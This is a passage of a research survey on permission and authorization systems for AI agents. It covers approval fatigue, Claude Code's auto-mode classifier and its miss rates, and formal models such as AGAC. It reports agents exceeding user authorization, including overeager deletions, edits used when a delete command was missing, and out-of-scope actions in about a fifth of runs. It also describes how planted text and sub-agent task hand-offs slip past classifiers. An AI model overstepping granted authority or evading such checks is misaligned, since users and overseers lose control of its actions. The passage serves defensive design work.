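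*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents. The commercial agents mostly offered either frequent prompts or automatic review by a model, which gave users little insight or control. For example, ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission policy covered, and the researchers found no way to approve these actions in advance.

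### How often people say yes

Anthropic first reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users do refuse some things, and they rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, though people also reject plans that are poor but not dangerous.

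The settings that users choose are more worrying. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. Five per cent of users allowed every command. Another 43 per cent had rules such as "allow anything that starts with `python`", which allows nearly as much because a Python script can run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

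Anthropic also tested the prompts directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Anthropic's classifier, a model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 per cent. The testers caught 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share of commands blocked to 89.6 per cent.

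The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so the study probably underestimates how careful a developer would be with a production database. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its classifier beats manual review. But low stakes don't easily explain why refusals of dangerous commands fell during the sessions, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

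Frequent prompts weaken the check because refusing a request interrupts the work, while approving one almost never has a visible bad result. After dozens of harmless requests, users have little reason to spend time reading the next one. Some users avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to run without asking.

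### A classifier in place of the prompt

In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules let the agent read files and make edits inside the project without review. Riskier actions go to a classifier: shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the launch of sub-agents. The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.

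Anthropic reported these error rates:

| Stages used | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | Overeager actions allowed, out of 52 | Artificial data thefts allowed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The overeager actions came from real sessions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Because there were only 52 of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

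The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This keeps the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision and excludes most planted text. The classifier also reviews tasks before an agent hands them to a sub-agent, because they would then count as a user's request. He and colleagues exploited this weakness in coding tools. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

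Two tests with unclear instructions produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets were not. Auto mode allowed 81.0 per cent of the actions that went too far, partly because the classifier never reviewed file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8 per cent of all changes. When an agent lacked the expected command for deleting something, it often edited the underlying file instead. The classifier also missed 70.3 per cent of the actions that went too far among those it did review.

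Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found out why by running the same tasks on newer versions of three coding agents. The agents' checkers approved between 54 and 93 per cent of out-of-scope actions. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files from certain experiments without mentioning that some belonged to a colleague.

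The researchers then added a sentence stating the scope, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and submitted the recorded actions again:

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Stronger checking models did not reliably help. One sharply reduced Claude Code's misses, but only because it refused to judge any action that reached Claude Code's second stage, and the software treats a missing verdict as a denial. Stating the scope helped the agents even more than the checkers. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the scope included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

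These sentences came from the benchmark's answer key. A real user would have to know the limits and remember to write them down, and a hijacked agent could ignore them. Still, the results suggest that much of what looks like poor judgment by a checker comes from a missing permission rule. A human approver who hasn't been told who owns the files would have the same trouble.

### What people understand when they approve

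A prompt can also fail because the person can't tell what it permits. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* linked 31 of its damage reports to prompts like this, which show a command but not its effect on the user's files.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0 per cent believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6 per cent sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Among the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7 per cent said they read them carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share may be higher, because people don't always notice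 when they become less careful.

Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most of an agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved some kinds of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who had not, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents.

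The same drift may occur in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' earlier and later decisions on code that agents submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, while approval of human contributions fell. Better agents could produce a similar rise, but the reviewers also commented less and took longer to get to each submission, which looks more like overload.

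### Predicting choices and setting rules in advance

One remedy is to predict what the user would choose. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in areas such as health, finance and entertainment. They built a model that predicted each person's choices from that person's earlier answers and those of similar participants. It was right 85.1 per cent of the time overall and 94.4 per cent when it was confident. With no earlier answers from the user, its accuracy was 66.9 per cent.

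Even the confident predictions were wrong about once in 18 decisions, which may be acceptable when sharing a food preference but not a bank statement. Participants also often shared too much or too little, so perfectly predicting their choices would sometimes repeat their mistakes. The problem would be worse for a model trained on the habits of tired users. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that tools not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

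Another remedy is to have users write general rules about consequences. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. One group was asked to approve every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

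| Design | Prompts per person | Time spent | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| Review by a model first | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

The rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which returned most decisions to them as prompts. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked only unrequested actions, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" instead. The shortfall compared with approving every action was statistically reliable, but the shortfall compared with model review was not after correction for multiple comparisons.

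In the group with model review, the model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who then approved 46 per cent of them. People who saw fewer prompts didn't examine them more closely, which complicates the case for reducing prompts. Eighteen actions in a day may be too few for fatigue to matter, as the worst results in Anthropic's study came after 50 prompts. Reducing prompts probably prevents some of the decline over a long session, but it doesn't make people good at judging requests.

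Narrower rules might settle more decisions in advance. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to one recipient, the software could propose a rule for that one and still ask about others. Janus, a research system that Yan discusses, turns one decision into a broader rule. Tests with simulated users showed, however, that a rule suited to one case may not fit the next.

### One approval for several steps, or for exactly one

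Grouping tool calls reduces the number of approval prompts without asking the user to predict future requests. Zhou and Zhang observe that several tool calls can carry out a single decision, so a system could ask for one approval for the group and reuse it while its conditions still hold. For the quarterly summary, the analyst might approve reading the sales table, writing a draft and submitting it for review. The software would then check each call against that list and ask again only if the agent needed something else.

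People may also judge a group of steps better than a single command, because they can see what the steps are for. The high rejection rate for Claude's plans is consistent with this. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou et al. in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming once at the end. That preference doesn't show that people catch more errors at checkpoints, and approving a plan offers no protection if the agent can depart from it unchecked.

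For serious actions, a system can instead bind the approval to one exact operation. *SUDP* (2026), short for Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, separates the agent from the credential it needs. Applied to the quarterly summary, it would work roughly like this:

1. The orchestrator proposes one operation, such as sending a particular text to Alice.
2. The approver signs a grant for that operation.
3. A custodian, the only component that can use the mail credential, checks that the grant is valid and matches the request.
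4. The custodian sends the message itself. The orchestrator never receives the credential.

An agent that changes the text or recipient after approval no longer has a matching grant. A macaroon with an approval condition gives similar protection, but the orchestrator holds that token itself. Exact binding requires a new decision for every operation, so using it for routine work would again produce too many prompts. It seems best suited to payments, outside messages and permanent deletions. Exact binding ensures that the system does what the approver signed, but the approver can still sign something harmful.

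### Whose yes counts

Zhou and Zhang give the example of a workflow that asks a source to answer only yes or no to the question "is this draft approved for external release?" A one-word answer can do harm here, as it can with the yes-or-no answers that FIDES lets through, because a "yes" can release confidential data. The system therefore has to check who gave the answer as well as what it was.

In the sales-summary system, several sources might answer yes:

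| Source of the yes | What it establishes | Should the mail service send the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| A retrieved document that contains the word "approved" | Somebody wrote the word | No |
| The reviewing service | A model found no fault with the draft | No |
| The analyst | The person who wants the summary sent still wants it sent | No |
| The approver, about yesterday's draft | The approver accepted a different text | No |
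| The approver, about this text and Alice's address | The designated person accepted this release | Yes |

Let R(o) be the set of people who may approve operation o. The mail service should accept a yes from person p at time t only if

p ∈ R(o), the answer refers to exactly o, and t is before the answer expires.

The system also has to confirm that p gave the answer and has not withdrawn it. The access matrix already covers part of this by letting only the approver write in the approval register. An orchestrator that collects a yes in a chat window and copies it into the register would defeat this rule, so the approver has to make the entry without the orchestrator's help. A no needs less scrutiny because it can't release anything, so the system could also accept one from the analyst or the reviewing service.

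Automatic checkers often judge whether the user wants an action without checking whether the user may authorise it. When *Ajar* (2026) put the instruction for a tool call in the user's own message, auto mode allowed every call in the test. This is reasonable when developers work on their own files, but in a company, an employee can sincerely request something that only the finance director may approve. Auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve a certain category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A company can add its own rules to that category, and they apply even when an employee makes the request.

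Claude Code checks the source of some permission settings. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a settings file inside a project can't switch the agent to auto mode or turn off its permission checks. Anyone who contributes to the project may be able to edit that file, but that doesn't entitle them to relax the checks on someone else's machine.

### When the approver is the confused deputy

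An approver can meet all these conditions and still be a confused deputy. Suppose a stranger writes in an order's comments field that Bob is the partner firm's new auditor and needs the customer list. The orchestrator treats the comment as true and asks the approver, "Send the customer list to the partner's auditor?", and the approver says yes. The right person has approved the exact message that the mail service sends, but the stranger chose the data and the recipient. The stranger has used the approver's authority to do something the stranger had no permission to do, as the Tymshare user did with the compiler's licence.

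ServiceNow's supervised mode depends on a reviewer noticing this kind of mismatch, which is hard when the misled agent also writes the explanation. Human approvers usually see that explanation. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before its classifier reviews an action, and found that the classifier was worse at catching overeager actions when it was given both the explanations and tool results.

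Ordinary software could write the approval request instead, using the actual arguments of the call. For Bob's message, the request would show the number of customer records, the full address and a note that the address came from an order comment rather than the company directory. Zhou and Zhang also want requests to explain what additional access an approval would permit and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. The approver could then see that the summary for Alice needs neither Bob nor the customer list.

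### How many organisations still require sign-off

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70 per cent of whom said their AI systems now make decisions and take actions that needed human approval a year earlier. About three in ten would let an agent change a production environment or run a security investigation with nobody checking its work. The accompanying comments come from an executive at Illumio, which sells containment software and probably sponsored the survey, so the company benefits from concern about agents with too much access.

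The 70 per cent figure doesn't measure how risky the newly permitted actions are, and dropping approval for harmless ones may be sensible. The answers about records and limits are harder to defend. Although 84 per cent claimed to know how their AI systems access data, only 49 per cent could see and audit every action an agent took. Only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls.

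Individual developers report a similar imbalance. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 63 per cent of respondents said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, but only 20 per cent logged or audited what their agents did. The sample was not representative, since it came from social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and almost two thirds of respondents lived in the United States. Without a log, a developer who approved a harmful command by habit may be unable to identify it later.

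## AGAC, a formal model of the whole system

Even when the right person approves the right message, the approval has to pass through several pieces of software before the message is sent. Each piece records the approval in its own terms, and a limit can be lost along the way. In November 2026, Wei and Xiong proposed a model called AGAC (Agentic Access Control) for keeping such limits intact from the original grant to the final effect. It combines ideas that earlier designs use separately, including attenuation, labels on data and shared records of what agents have done.

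### How "send this summary to Alice" becomes "send mail"

Zhou and Zhang use a mail example to show how a limit can disappear even though every check works. Suppose the mail service in the sales-summary system relied on a token instead of looking for an approval in the register:

1. The analyst permits the orchestrator to send this summary to Alice.
2. The system writes a policy that correctly names the summary and Alice.
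3. An authorization server turns the policy into a token. The only suitable scope is "send mail", so the token mentions neither the summary nor Alice.
4. Planted text persuades the orchestrator to send the customer list to Bob.
5. The mail service confirms that the token is genuine, current and good for sending mail. It sends the list.

The mail service can't recover the lost limits from the token, because the token doesn't contain them. Either the service has to receive the limits and check them, or something else has to enforce them before the request arrives.

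Zhou and Zhang turn this into a condition. Let P be the approved policy, and let M(P) be the tokens and rules that implement it. Let E(M(P)) be the effects that those controls allow, and let α translate these effects into the policy's terms. The implementation preserves the policy only if

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ allowed(P),

where allowed(P) is the set of effects that the policy permits. Here that set has one member, sending the summary to Alice. If the only texts were the summary and the customer list, and the only addresses were Alice's and Bob's, the token would allow four messages, three of which the analyst never approved.

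An implementation that blocks some approved messages still satisfies the condition, but does less useful work. Software can check the condition if the policy and the tools' effects are both written in a suitably restricted formal language, α never understates what a call can reach, and the tools cannot act unmonitored.

Ordinary OAuth scopes fall well short of this. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as `email.send` doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the chain of delegation. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can add details of a particular transaction. The researchers consider it helpful but insufficient, because someone still has to connect a task described in ordinary language to the exact final action.

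### Authority as a set of effects

Wei and Xiong describe an agent's authority by the effects it may cause, rather than by the tools it may call. An effect consists of an action, a resource and, where relevant, the recipients and an amount, for example "disclose the summary to Alice" or "spend $40". Permission to call a mail tool covers many different effects, and can cover more if the developer changes the tool.

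A grant lists the permitted effects, which form the set C. It also contains obligations, such as getting an approval first, and rules about which sources may settle choices that the grant leaves open. For example, a rule might allow the company directory to supply Alice's address. The grant also has conditions, such as an expiry time, and a version number that changes when someone revises or withdraws the grant.

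The model has five parts, which Wei and Xiong call planes. Suppose the orchestrator has given the delivery job to a sub-agent, which now asks the mail service to send the summary to Alice:

| Part | Why the request passes | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The analyst's grant permits disclosing the summary to Alice after approval, and the approver has accepted this text | The approver accepted only yesterday's draft |
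| Plan | The orchestrator's plan reads the approved records, writes a draft and sends the summary, all within the grant | The plan also uploads the records to an outside analysis service |
| Delegation | The sub-agent's grant contains only this disclosure and keeps the approval requirement | The sub-agent's grant omits the approval requirement |
| Data flow | The summary's label shows that it came from the approved records, and the grant allows its release to Alice | Somebody has pasted a payroll figure into it |
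| State | The grant is still in force, and the one permitted message hasn't gone out | The analyst has withdrawn the grant |

One test combines these parts. Let π be the plan, and let κ(c) be the set of effects that call c might have. The software permits the plan only if

κ(c) ⊆ C for every call c in π,

all obligations are met, the labels allow every flow of data, and the shared record has room for any amount or count. Delegation affects the test by determining which C applies. For the sub-agent's request, it is the narrower set in the sub-agent's own grant.

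Wei and Xiong also write a condition for the plan, which requires the union of all the κ(c) to lie within C. At any single moment, this is the same as the condition above, but the software checks the whole plan before work starts and after each revision, then checks each call again just before it runs, in case the plan or a tool has changed.

AGAC also sorts effects by whether someone can undo them. A standing grant may cover reading and reversible changes, but a grant for irreversible effects needs fresh human approval. AGAC counts every disclosure as irreversible, so an assistant that answers mail all day would need either many approvals or one broad one. Neither option is attractive, given how people respond to frequent prompts.

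### Effect contracts

The test is only as good as the software's knowledge of what a call can do. Zhou and Zhang suggested recording this in effect contracts, which describe what a call may read, who may receive the data, and what the call may change elsewhere. Wei and Xiong made these contracts a formal part of their model, and require that

Effects(c) ⊆ κ(c),

where Effects(c) contains everything that call c actually does. A contract may list too much, in which case the software may block permitted work. If it omits something, the software may allow an effect that nobody authorised, and nothing at the enforcement point will show that this has happened.

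A useful contract depends on the call's arguments. For a message to Bob, it lists a disclosure to Bob, which the software refuses because the grant mentions only Alice. If the mail service can certify only that its tool may send anything to anyone, the contract is too broad for the grant, and the software refuses even the message to Alice. The loss of detail now blocks every message instead of letting every message through, as it did in the earlier example. This is safer, but a company whose mail is blocked will be tempted to widen the grant.

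Tools can also change while keeping the same name and arguments, for example by starting to forward their data to another company. AGAC therefore ties each contract to one version of a service, and the enforcement point refuses a call if the service reports a different version. The service's operator or an authorised auditor signs the contract, and a public log records it so that nobody can quietly show different contracts to different customers. The version check catches updates that a service reports, but a service that changes its behaviour and keeps reporting the old version will pass until somebody notices.

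In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) built a system that uses a simpler form of this idea. Each application supplies a function that determines which resources a call needs. The system subtracts the resources that the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing remains. They assume that the application describes its calls truthfully, but even a truthful description can be incomplete. For example, an agent with access to only this week's calendar may learn about next week's meetings because this week's entries are marked "weekly".

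Errors in existing tool descriptions suggest how much work it would take to write accurate contracts. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. They found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 9.93 per cent, and at least one in 35 per cent of the servers. Another 2,170 tools had no description. The researchers then checked 200 flagged tools and 200 passed tools by hand, and found that the model had wrongly flagged 8 and wrongly passed 5. Because the model passed far more tools than it flagged, the true number of mismatches is probably a few hundred higher.

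Not every mismatch would make a contract unsafe. In the most common kind, 35.4 per cent of the total, the description included something the tool couldn't do. Undeclared side effects are more serious for access control and were the main fault in 24.8 per cent of the mismatches, or roughly 470 tools. In the researchers' example, a tool described as only reporting the weather also saves the city to the user's profile and sends the query to an analytics service. Developers might take more care with a contract they had to sign than with these informal descriptions, but they would still have to find out what their code and its outside services do.

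### Five theorems and what they assume

Wei and Xiong prove five results about the model:

| Result | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Delegation can't add authority: no sub-agent gets an effect outside the original grant | Signed grants that carry the actual limits, and an enforcement point that checks every effect |
| Data can't add authority: planted text can influence which permitted effects occur, but can't permit a new one | Signed grants and contracts that travel separately from ordinary data, and a check on every effect |
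| Every effect that occurs lies within the grant | True contracts, and no way for an effect to avoid the check |
| Agents that share a budget can't exceed it | A shared record that reserves amounts in one indivisible step, refuses requests when it is unavailable, and doesn't count a retry as a new operation |
| A chain of enforcement points loses no restriction | Labels and limits that keep their meaning at every boundary |

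The proofs are short because the results follow almost directly from the assumptions. For the third result, suppose call c produces effect e. The contract is true, so e is in κ(c). The enforcement point checked the call, so κ(c) is within C. Therefore e is within C. The reasoning is hard to fault, and it is useful in practice because it shows which guarantee fails when an assumption fails.

The second result doesn't prevent planted text from influencing choices within a grant. If the analyst's grant permits sending the summary to either Alice or Bob, planted text may be able to get it sent to Bob. Wei and Xiong would let only designated sources, such as the directory, determine the recipient. Planted text can also make an agent give up on a task, since the theorem limits only which effects the system permits. The result also depends on accurate contracts, because a call with an undeclared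 effect could do something outside the grant.

The assumption that contracts are true seems the hardest to meet. Wei and Xiong admit that they can't guarantee this for outside services whose code nobody can inspect, and that anyone who steals a signing key can issue false contracts until the owner revokes the key. Complete coverage is also hard, because one service without an enforcement point leaves a gap. Many of the live MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues found didn't even require authentication.

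The fifth result needs changes to the protocols. Wei and Xiong want each message to carry a label, a hash of the grant's limits, the grant's version and a sequence number. Neither MCP nor A2A defines such fields. In the model, if a receiving service can't express a permitted effect, the boundary must refuse the translation. If the service can't express a restriction, the translation drops the restriction, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the chain enforces it. Refusing in both cases would be safer, because an approval requirement matters as much as a recipient's name. Losing it silently would repeat the failure in the mail example.

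The first and fourth assumptions are easier to meet inside one company. Macaroons and similar tokens can already narrow authority at each hop. Wei and Xiong cite tests of cA2A on 5,400 generated delegation chains, in which verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per hop. An ordinary database can reserve part of a budget, but keeping a record of such reservations between organisations that don't trust one another is still an open problem.

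### Fifty-five systems and no measurements

Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems with the five parts of their model and found none that covered them all. Their entries for some of the systems in earlier sections are:

| Systems | Parts covered | Main gap, according to Wei and Xiong |
|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Plan | Doesn't link plans to effect contracts |
| Progent | Grant, delegation | Effect contracts and changes in tools |
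| SAGA | Delegation | Narrowing of authority, and state |
| AIP, SUDP | Delegation, state | Reservations across several services |
| CaMeL, FIDES, LLMbda | Grant, data flow | Enforcement on devices and in protocols |
| Multi-CaMeL | Delegation, data flow | Who may relax a label |

Many groups have worked on writing policies, but very few on budgets, retries and revocation across services. The table also marks three guidance documents as covering all five parts, including Google DeepMind's roadmap for controlling AI and OpenAI's advice to businesses. Wei and Xiong set these apart because they describe good practice without a formal test that software could apply, so the finding is about technical mechanisms. It also partly reflects the categories, since Wei and Xiong chose the five parts and few of the other researchers had set out to cover them. Still, a company that wants all five kinds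 of protection today has to combine several systems and make sure limits carry over between them.

AGAC itself is a specification. Wei and Xiong published data formats and a reference architecture, but they didn't measure a deployed system, so nobody knows how many legitimate tasks it would block or what its contracts and records would cost to maintain. They propose six measures for future tests, including how long revocation takes and how many approvals each completed task needs. Another, the over-grant index, compares the permitted effects C with the smallest set Eₘᵢₙ that would be enough for the task:

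|C \ Eₘᵢₙ| / |C ∪ Eₘᵢₙ|.

If a grant permits ten effects and the task needs four of them, the index is 6/10 = 0.6. The index measures excess authority that an attack success rate misses, but it counts every effect equally, so unnecessary access to a lunch menu raises it as much as unnecessary access to the payroll.

### Whether authorization can stand in for alignment

Wei and Xiong argue that the "control plane" for agents should be authorization instead of model alignment. They mean that rules outside the model should determine what an agent can do, whether or not the model reliably acts as people intend.

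Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, make the most forceful argument for this view. When a model writes something defamatory, the harm is in the text, so training the model to refuse can work. But whether the command `delete_user(7731)` is harmful depends on whether the user authorised the deletion. Li and Zhao write this condition as auth(a) ⊆ A, where auth(a) is the authority that action a uses and A is the authority the user granted. They argue that the model's input doesn't contain A, so training on inputs and outputs can't teach a model to respect it.

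The AGAC paper cites experiments in which training agents to reject prompt injections made them worse. One trained model carried out planted requests to delete accounts 78 per cent of the time when the requests lacked the usual warning words, although the original model had refused. Models with such training also failed at the first step of 47 to 77 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 3 per cent for the original.

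These results are evidence against some kinds of training, but the general argument goes too far. The model's input often lacks the grant because nobody has put it there. When Yang and colleagues told coding agents the limits of their tasks, the agents stopped exceeding them, so a model can evidently follow limits it has been given. The better argument for an outside check is that a model can't verify that a grant in its context is genuine, while an enforcement point can check the grant's signature.

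Current models also exceed their authority often enough to need such a check. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The rate was 19.1 per cent in runs where they completed the task, so completing a task doesn't indicate that the agent stayed within its limits. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the problem.

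Even an agent that faithfully served its user would need permissions. Michael and Roesner point out that permissions sometimes have to stop an agent from doing what its user wants, because users need limits too, as when an employee asks for a colleague's salary.

Sharma and Grossman write that their permission system "cannot ensure that the *correct* action is performed", and call access control necessary but insufficient. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to fit a meeting into a calendar, and the agent makes room by deleting other events. Withholding permission to delete prevents this. But if the user asks the agent to reorganise the week, it may need that permission, and no access rule can determine which meeting the user would least mind losing. Muruaga calls this limit the "alignment boundary" of Bounded Agents, whose rules don't determine whether a single authorised action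 is the right one.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) treats judging whether an action matches what the user wanted as the basic problem, and permission rules as one way of approaching it. Users can't list every permission before a task starts, because new steps come up along the way, and many security decisions depend on what an action means. Li and Zhao's definition of a safe action is partly consistent with this view, since it requires the action to accomplish the user's intent as well as stay within the grant.

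The sales summary could pass every check and still be misleading. The orchestrator could leave out a region's losses, and if the approver missed the omission, the system would send the report to the right person with all five parts of AGAC working as designed. A malicious model could also hide customer details in the wording. Wei and Xiong exclude such covert channels from their guarantees and concede that authorization doesn't make an agent "competent or benign".

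How much this leaves to alignment depends on the grant. If H is the set of harmful effects, permission checks can block those outside C, but the model still has to use its judgment to avoid those in C ∩ H. For sending one approved text to one address, C ∩ H is small. For "look after my inbox", it includes deleting an important message, accepting a bad offer and insulting a client. The claim about the control plane is therefore persuasive for narrow tasks and for preventing the worst outcomes in broad ones. In open-ended work, most of the everyday risk comes from actions the grant allows. Someone also has to understand the user's intent to write the grant, which is the first open problem Li and Zhao list.
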